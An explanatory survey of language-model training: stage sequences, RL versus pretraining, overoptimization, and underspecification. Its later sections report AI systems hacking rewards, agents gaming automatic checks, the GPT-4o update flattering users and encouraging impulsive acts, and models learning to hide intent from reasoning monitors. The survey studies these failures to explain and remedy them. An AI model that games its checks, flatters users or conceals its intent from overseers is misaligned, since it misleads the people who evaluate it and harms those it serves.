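Liu's team used weight averaging after Instella's main training run, which had produced a model with an average score of 77.78 over 12 tests. They trained three versions of that model further on slightly different mixtures of about 100 billion tokens, and these scored 79.23, 79.11 and 79.73. A model with the average of their weights scored 80.90 and beat all three on every test except a set of school mathematics problems. It takes no more compute to run than any one of them, but producing it took three extra training runs.

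The three versions had the same starting point, which makes averaging much more likely to work. Two networks trained from different random weights can do the same job with their units in a different order, and averaging them would mix unrelated units.

Choosing a single checkpoint can mean giving up some of one ability to gain in another. At a later stage, Liu's team tried four data mixtures and kept the model that recovered best in mathematics and code. Its score on RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts, was 79.4, down from 83.9 before that stage. Checkpoints with the same loss can also behave differently on new inputs.

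### Training after release

Unlike most language models, some systems keep training while people use them. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan et al., 2013) describes how Google's system predicted whether a user would click on an ad, then used the user's response as the label for an update. Because each prediction came before its label, Google could train the system on all the data and still test it on examples it had not yet learned from.

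Such systems have no final step, so the schedules above do not fit them. If the learning rate shrank to zero, the model would stop adapting to changes in what people click on. The model also affects its own training data, since it gets no clicks to learn from on ads it never selects.

Language models can learn from their users in a similar way. In September 2025, the developers of the coding tool Cursor described using reinforcement learning on a model that suggests code, with a reward based on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The policy gradient requires suggestions from the current model, so they had to keep releasing new checkpoints to users. Releasing each checkpoint and collecting the data for the next update took about two hours.

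## Joining several training stages in one language model

Instella-MoE went through seven training stages, beginning with pretraining. Each later stage started from weights that an earlier stage had produced. Its developers published the data mixtures, settings and scores, so outsiders can follow what each stage did. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the other tests are those used for DeepSeek-R1.

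| Stage | Data | Signal | Scale | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, mathematics, code and science | Next-token loss | 7.1 trillion tokens | General language and knowledge |
| Mid-training | A smaller selection with more mathematics, code and reasoning | Next-token loss | About 100 billion tokens for each of three versions | GSM8K from 70.9 to 77.1 |
| Long-context training | Scientific PDFs and long web pages, then mathematics and code | Next-token loss | 214 billion tokens | Longest input from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens |
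| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Answers with written-out reasoning | Next-token loss on the answers | 2.9 million examples, then 512,000 selected ones | Reasons before answering requests |
| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | Preference loss | 150,000 pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0 from 40.9 to 46.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Requests with instructions that a program can check | Share of the instructions obeyed | 29,800 prompts, 1,400 steps | IF-Eval from 77.1 to 84.1 |
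| On-policy distillation | The model's own answers | Token probabilities from two teachers | 512 answers per step | Keeps most of that gain and restores mathematics |

### What the later stages cost

Several stages damaged skills the model already had. Training on long documents lowered its GSM8K score from 77.1 to 62.8, so Liu and colleagues then trained it on 20 billion tokens chosen to repair the loss. A broad mixture of text raised the score only to 64.5. The mixture they kept, which had much more mathematics and code, raised it to 81.5.

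For the last part of fine-tuning, the team chose many of the mathematics and code examples based on the model's mistakes. The model answered a set of questions, and a second model judged the answers and described what training data would help with each failure. A larger model turned these descriptions into search queries, which were used to retrieve matching examples. The team picked the rest of the 512,000 examples, including all those on other subjects, at random. The model's average score on 11 tests was 1.5 points higher than when the team picked every example at random.

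In preference training, the better answer in each pair came from a model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion. The contrast is meant to teach the model something even when copying the better answers no longer helps. At first this stage made Instella worse. Mixtures of experts usually have a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts, and the team had set its strength for much higher learning rates. With the mechanism on, 54% of tokens went to a different first-choice expert than before the stage. Switching it off cut this to 5%, and the average score then rose slightly, although IF-Eval fell from 81.5 to 77.1.

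Reinforcement learning more than reversed that fall, but the model's score on the 2025 AIME dropped from 73.2 to 65.2. The team therefore used the resulting model only as a teacher. They went back to the weights from before RL and trained those on their own answers, with an advantage for each token of

advantage = ln π_teacher − ln π_student.

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is +0.69. For prompts with checkable instructions, the teacher was the RL-trained model. For all other prompts, it was a frozen copy of the student's starting weights, so the advantage began near zero and then discouraged the student from moving away from its original behavior. The final model scored 83.7 on IF-Eval and 73.4 on the AIME.

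Instella's RL training covered at most 12 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the number used in pretraining. Commercial developers seem to rely on RL more. Scale AI, which supplies them with training data, said that RL accounted for over half of its training work (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). That figure covers only one supplier's work and doesn't measure compute.

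### Repeating the whole sequence in chess

Instella's developers took one model through one sequence of stages, so their scores can't show how the result of RL depends on the pretraining before it. Testing this requires repeating the sequence with many different amounts of pretraining, which is too expensive for large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test with chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

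They kept the usual order of stages:

1. In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. Four tokens encode each move, and the whole vocabulary has 81 tokens.
2. In fine-tuning, the models learned from 33,000 puzzles with reasoning traces. A pretrained model proposed possible continuations, and the researchers merged these into a tree, wrote out its branches one after another, and put the best line at the end as the answer. The "reasoning" therefore consists of chess moves and contains no words.
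3. In RL, the models practiced on 62,300 puzzles using GRPO, with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

The RL runs used four of the model sizes, with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights. For each size, they started from checkpoints with 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations of size and pretraining, each trained for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. The main score was pass@1, the chance that a single attempt solves a puzzle.

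With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can pretrain for longer and start RL from a better model, or stop pretraining sooner and leave more for RL. When the total was small, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pretraining. As the total grew, extra pretraining helped less and less, and the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million weights. A formula fitted to all the runs gives a best RL share of about 20% at the budget where 50 million weights becomes the best model size, and about 28% where 680 million does. A somewhat different split would give only slightly worse results.

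The formula predicts pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

pass@1 = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C/10²⁰).

Here L is the pretraining loss on held-out human games, C is the number of operations spent on RL, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. The first term is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85e^(−12.85L).

A checkpoint with a loss of 0.60 on predicting human moves should score about 9% on the puzzles after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and one with a loss of 0.50 should score about 24%. According to a separate fit, they would score about 4% and 10% before RL. So a modest difference in this loss goes with a large difference in puzzle solving, and RL widens the gap.

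Checkpoints with lower loss almost always did better after RL, with a rank correlation of −0.99 at the highest level of RL compute. The gain g was harder to predict and depended mostly on the number of pretraining tokens. Ten times as many tokens added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the benefit of each tenfold increase in RL compute. The formula must eventually fail because pass@1 cannot exceed 100%, but most of the runs stopped well before their scores leveled off. When Shen's team fitted the formula without the 680-million-weight runs and then used it to predict their results, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with less than 2 for each of the smaller sizes.

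They checked the pattern on mathematics with a language model of about 1 billion weights. They saved 14 checkpoints during pretraining on mostly mathematical text, at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, then gave each one the same fine-tuning and RL. Again, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to chess, but the check used one model size and measured only pass@1.

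### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

A rise in pass@1 could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now more reliably solves problems it previously solved only occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

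Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, the rates are 90% and 0.1%.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 16% | 64% | 96% |
| After RL | 45% | 51% | 56% |

RL has nearly tripled the score for a single attempt, but the original model does better with 16 attempts or more.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover in real models on tests of mathematics, code and reasoning about images. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. To check that lucky guesses did not explain the result, Yue's team read the pretrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found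 at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that current RL makes solutions the model can already produce more likely and can narrow the range of problems it can solve, while training on a stronger model's answers could widen that range.

Other models show no crossover. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), RL-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed well ahead of the originals up to 16 attempts, although the gap narrowed for a model with 1.5 billion weights. But 16 attempts may be too few to reveal a crossover, since the original models that Yue's team tested often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

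The pass@16 results in chess partly support Yue and colleagues. Pass@16 rose with RL for the smallest of the four models but stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for the larger ones. More pretraining often raised it more than the same compute used for RL. Shen and colleagues could also examine the result more closely, because they could calculate the probability of every legal move before and after RL.

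If RL only strengthened existing preferences, it might act like raising every probability to the same power and rescaling. With a power of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely option gains probability and the order stays the same. In one 50-million-weight model, the best-fitting power after 750 steps was 1.35, so RL did sharpen the model's choices on average. But this power accounted for only about 17% of the change in the move probabilities.

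On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the most likely, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In one hard position, the pretrained model gave about 95% to a wrong move and almost nothing to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the right move the most likely, although another wrong move remained likely. Such mixed effects can raise pass@1 while leaving pass@16 unchanged.

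Shen's team uses the term "tail discovery" for RL raising the probability of unlikely moves, but its 5% threshold includes moves the model could already find by the standard of Yue's team. A model that plays a move 4% of the time has a probability of over 99% of finding it at least once in 128 attempts. If a puzzle requires three such moves in a row, the probability of playing all three in one attempt is only about 1 in 16,000. RL can therefore make a full solution practical to find even when the model could already find each of its moves. Tail discovery is still evidence against uniform sharpening, but it does not prove that RL creates solutions from nothing.

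### Training at the edge of what a model can do

A stricter test requires problems that the model cannot solve even in many attempts, and researchers must know exactly what its pretraining data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) met both requirements in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by using artificial word problems. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

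On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue's team would expect. The pretrained model could already solve nearly all of these in 128 attempts, so pass@128 had little room to rise. When RL used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved occasionally, pass@128 rose both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. The pretrained model had almost never solved the longer ones. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard worked less well, as one would expect with GRPO, because the model learns only from questions it gets right some but not all of the time.

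The model still had to learn the basics in pretraining. In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of the pretraining data used a second kind of story, always in problems with just two operations. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, RL failed to extend the model's skills to the second kind of story. At 1%, it succeeded on problems with up to 20 operations.

Zhang's team also split a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL, with both stages using problems of 11 to 14 operations. Giving RL 20% of the compute produced the best pass@1 on problems of that length. Giving it 80% worked better on longer, harder problems, where combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8 points.

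These findings explain much of the disagreement. Yue's team tested pretrained models on mathematics and code, which pretraining already covers heavily, and found that RL mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. The experiments with artificial problems show that RL can also train a model to combine steps it knows into solutions it almost never produced before. However, those experiments used controlled problems and tiny models, and nobody can measure the pretraining coverage of a large commercial model as precisely.

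### One rule for every stage

Pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning already share a loss, so RL is the main obstacle to treating all the stages as one process. Song and colleagues (October 2026) argue that the separation is a convention. They start from MaxRL, a method Tajwar and others introduced earlier that year. MaxRL raises the logarithm of the model's chance of success instead of the chance itself.

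Let p be the total probability that the model gives to all the right answers to a question, y₁, y₂ and so on. The slope of a probability is the probability times the slope of its logarithm, as in the policy gradient, so

∇ln p = (π(y₁)/p)∇ln π(y₁) + (π(y₂)/p)∇ln π(y₂) + …

The fraction π(y)/p is how often the answer y appears among the model's correct answers. The formula is therefore the gradient for ordinary cross-entropy training on the model's own correct answers, with the sign reversed because the loss goes down as ln p goes up. The program holds this set of answers fixed for one update, and then the updated model produces a new set.

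The model makes several attempts at each question. The program gives each wrong answer a weight of zero and each right answer a weight of 1 divided by the success rate. If two of eight attempts are right, each right answer gets a weight of 4, and if only one is right, it gets a weight of 8. A question therefore has the same total weight whether the model solves it often or rarely, as long as at least one attempt succeeds. In plain REINFORCE, every right answer has a weight of 1, so questions that the model usually solves count for more.

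When every source of data uses the same loss, developers can mix web text, worked examples and the model's own correct answers in a single batch, in any proportions they choose. The usual separate stages are the special case in which all the data comes from one source at a time. Mixing might also prevent the kind of damage that Instella's developers had to repair, because the model would keep training on the data behind its earlier skills.

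Song's team first tested this on a model with 124 million weights, trained on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked logic puzzles. In the staged runs, the worked puzzles came between pretraining and RL. In the mixed runs, they were part of the last stretch of pretraining, and in many cases part of RL too. The best mixed runs ended with higher accuracy than the best staged ones, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Before RL, a staged model had done better on the standard puzzles, but the mixed models had a lower loss on held-out pretraining text, which in the chess study was associated with better results after RL.

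Mixed training's advantage over staged training is less consistent when both get the same total compute. On puzzles of the sizes used in training, staged training was more accurate at intermediate budgets and generally had a higher pass@16. Mixed training led at almost every budget only on larger puzzles. The team also averaged the RL results over just two seeds and picked the best of several mixtures, so luck may account for part of mixed training's advantage.

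The second test used a model with 760 million weights, which learned mathematics through RL while up to 5% of its tokens came from a general mid-training collection. Mathematics accuracy fell very slightly as the share of general text grew. The model predicted the general text better than before RL, whereas the staged model got worse at it. Coding accuracy fell with more mixing. Stopping the mixing halfway through training improved coding accuracy but lost some of the improvement on general text. The team also tried the more common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but no penalty strength they tested matched the overall results of mixing.

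The mixed models were also better starting points for a new task. After 4,000 further updates of RL on coding, all were more accurate than the staged model on both coding tests, although they had started out less accurate. The model with 5% mixing did best.

The larger of the two models has only about a twentieth as many weights as Instella, and most of the runs applied RL to a single kind of task. Song's team found no mixture or schedule that was best for everything, and does not yet have a formula for choosing one in advance. With a shared loss, developers don't need separate algorithms, but they still have to decide what the model should learn from and when.

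## When the score rewards the wrong thing

Training raises whatever score the developers chose, and that score usually stands in for something harder to measure. A model may earn a high score in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

An early example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. When OpenAI trained an agent to earn these points, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

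The update rule worked correctly. If the normal route passes 20 targets a minute and the loop hits three every six seconds, or 30 a minute, the loop earns more, so training makes it more likely. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which gives points along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behavior scores best. One repair is to give each position on the course a value and reward only the change in value. A boat that circles back to the same place then earns nothing, because its gains and losses cancel.

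### When the proxy ranks behavior correctly

A score used in place of the real goal is called a proxy. A proxy can mislead training even if it ranks every individual behavior correctly. Suppose three behaviors have true values of 10, 6 and 0, and the proxy scores them 10, 4 and 0. A policy that always chooses the second behavior has a true value of 6 and a proxy score of 4. A policy that chooses the first behavior half the time and the third the other half averages 5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the true value.

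*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves that if policies can mix behaviors in any proportions, two rewards always allow a trade like this unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that training produces a worse result overall. In the example, enough training would lead to the first behavior, which is best on both scores.

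### Overoptimization in an experiment

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. But a reward model that learns from human feedback is also a proxy, and optimizing it too far can make the real results worse, a problem called overoptimization. Measuring this directly would take a huge number of human judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in place of people.

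Their "gold" model was a reward model from the InstructGPT project with 6 billion weights. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimized a language model against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold model scored the results.

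The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The number α measures how fast the answers improve at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors count later on. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers would give a gain of about 0.75, the best of 150 would give 1, and the best of 22,000 would give 0.75 again. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with a test up to n = 60,000.

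Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the harm grew more slowly. More comparisons also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It acted like early stopping, although the team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both with a normal distribution. The share of any proxy gain that is real is then

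Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, 80% of each gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score, so the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

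The experiment leaves out one source of error, because the gold model defines what counts as good. Real people don't always pick the answers that would serve them best.

### What later work found

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold score. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

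Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much more optimization a larger set of comparisons can support. Their gold model had 70 billion weights, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of candidate answers that gave the highest gold score. This number grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, and √(ln M) rises by only about 40% over the range they tested.

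They also proved an upper limit for a simplified version of the problem:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons justify an increase in K of only about 2.3.

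The evidence for slowing returns is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. With the smallest proxy, ln M fit almost as well as the square root of ln M, though the results for larger proxies favored the square root. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the proxy, and they used no preferences from people.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

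OpenAI traced one unwanted habit from a reward through several versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model spoke to them in an oddly familiar way. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

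The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a clue in the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

The instructions explained some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

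Even a small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but two of them mention goblins and score 0.1 higher. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes the size of the gap, so it gives those two the same advantage as if they were the only correct answers. Real answers differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect in any one group, but a consistent preference can build up over many updates.

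OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion during training, from a lower starting level. The same weights produce answers with and without the instructions, and nothing in the update limits a change to one kind of answer.

The habit then also spread through supervised fine-tuning. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples, so a word that becomes more common in the outputs also becomes more common in the examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. "Raccoon," "troll," "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal habits, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

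OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The comparison of outputs for the same tasks is good evidence that the reward favored these words. The evidence for the rest of the chain is weaker, because OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the habit disappeared. Mentions dropped after Nerdy's retirement, but users also stopped sending the instructions that encouraged playful language, which could explain the drop. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward favored creatures.

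### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had made a more serious mistake a year earlier. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. They included better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

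Changing the weights of two reward signals can reverse which answer scores higher, even if neither signal becomes less accurate. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality counts for 70% of the reward and approval for 30%, the honest answer receives the higher reward, 0.68 to 0.62. If each counts for half, the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.60.

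The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

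The user trial was a poor safeguard against this error. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so it had the same bias as the new reward. If people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, a more flattering model will look better in both training and testing. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

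By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem in use. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

### Agents and automatic checks

Automatic checks avoid the problem of flattery, but a model that can run code and edit files may find ways to pass them without doing the work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites evidence that OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about its grader as reinforcement learning went on. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that a training run had sometimes rewarded unintended ways of completing tasks and that these had become more common, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before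 Hugging Face breach*.

Further training on the same reward is unlikely to help, because the hack earns the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple test environments from 2017 for language models and found that reinforcement learning did not correct the failures. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text-based games, and most hacked more often as the games got harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced the hacking but did not end it. Models that kept a memory between games tended to repeat a hack once they had used it.

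Models now differ widely in how often they hack their reward. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as far less likely to cheat. A low rate in only 25 scenarios doesn't rule out other kinds of hacks. Even harmless hacks matter, because training on them can lead to other misbehavior.

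### Better checks and scored reasoning

The most direct remedy is to correct the score. For reward models that overrate features such as length and polish, *HARVE* (2026) proposes editing the last layer without further training. Across eight reward models, this raised the share of correct preferences in the targeted categories by 21.1 percentage points, and it beat the best fine-tuning method in the comparison by 13.7 points. These figures measure the reward models' choices, not the behavior of a language model trained on them. The method also targets known weaknesses, and a language model may learn to exploit others.

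Checking the reasoning as well as the answer leaves less room for lucky guesses and invalid shortcuts. In their experiments with artificial word problems, Zhang and colleagues used the reward

R = αR_answer + (1 − α)R_steps,

where R_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and R_steps is the share of correct steps. The best balance was α = 0.2. With this setting, a right answer with half its steps correct earns 0.6, while a wrong answer with 90% of its steps correct earns 0.72. A stricter version gave no reward unless every step was correct. Adding step checks raised pass@1 by 4% to 5% on problems longer than those used in training, and the models made fewer errors in the structure of their reasoning.

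The researchers could score the steps accurately because they had generated the problems and knew every correct step. Developers rarely have this information for real tasks. Judging a model's written reasoning for bad intentions is also risky. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* reports that OpenAI found models can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

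### Several signals and audits

Another remedy is to combine several reward models, so that a language model gains less by exploiting the errors of any one of them. How well this works depends on how different their errors are. If k models have errors with the same variance v, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes 40% of the variance. Even with an unlimited number of models, it could remove only half.

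Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this pattern in practice. Groups of reward models did better than single ones, especially when the models differed in their pretraining seeds and not only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking remained because every model in the group made similar errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which cautious ways of combining the scores greatly reduced overoptimization, particularly when the preference labels were noisy. An extra signal can also make the total worse, as in the GPT-4o update, if its errors all point the same way and it takes weight from a better signal.

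Audits of rewarded outputs can find errors in a reward that its designers did not anticipate. Comparing answers with and without creature words quickly pointed OpenAI to the faulty reward. But the company did this only after the habit had spread through several models, and it had to know which words to look for. Sycophancy is harder to audit because no single word identifies it. A person or another model would first have to judge which answers were flattering, and that judgment could also be wrong.

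## Why a good score leaves other behaviour open

Even a score that is correct on every training input leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. The loss has no term for inputs outside the training data, and many settings of the weights can fit that data equally well but give different outputs elsewhere. The settings a training run produces depend on the architecture, the update rule, the order of the data and chance.

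The two-weight model from the discussion of generalization, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how a perfect score can leave other behaviour open. Suppose that in all the available data, including the held-out examples, the two inputs are equal and the right answer is their sum. Any weights that add up to 2 then fit every example. But for inputs of 1 and 0, the output is w₁, which could be any number. Both weights get the same slope at every step, so plain gradient descent never changes the difference between them.

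| Setup | Final weights | Output for inputs of 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Random start at 0.3 and −0.1 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Start at 0, with a learning rate three times as large for w₂ | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A single weight shared by both inputs | 1 and 1 | 1 |

All four runs reach a loss of zero. Adding one training example with unequal inputs would rule out every solution except 1 and 1.

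### Same test score, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.6 and D = 2.5. But by the standard formula for the share of the population infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD), the first pair gives 30% and the second gives 6%. When the researchers fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on their initial guess for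 D.

They then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and tested them on the ordinary held-out images and on distorted versions of them.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
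| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A model's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted ones, so a developer could not have used the usual test to pick the models that handled distortion better. Two of the networks gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary images and to 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Some of that increase is expected because models that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree.

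The problem remained even when models started from the same pretrained weights. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger classifier 30 times from a single checkpoint. The standard deviation of its accuracy was again 0.1 points on ordinary images, but 1.9 points on images with changed contrast. The random seed also affected how strongly language models of the time linked professions with gender. On a test of sentence similarity, 100 fine-tuned models scored between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

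### Seeds in newer models

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar pattern in a 2-billion-weight language model that transcribes speech. They fine-tuned it on 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six seeds. On held-out audiobooks, the error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, the error rates differed by 8.57 points, and the seed with the best audiobook score did worst.

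The differences were larger for some speakers than for others. On another test, the error rate for Black speakers, the group for which the model performed worst, varied by 4.68 points across seeds. Resampling the test recordings for a single trained model, the usual way of reporting uncertainty, gave an interval only 1.76 points wide.

All six runs began with identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the variation remained without dropout. This suggests that data order caused it, although Ginjala and colleagues did not control for small differences in how the chips carry out the arithmetic. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect but did not remove it. Going over the 460 hours three times instead of once slightly increased the seed's effect.

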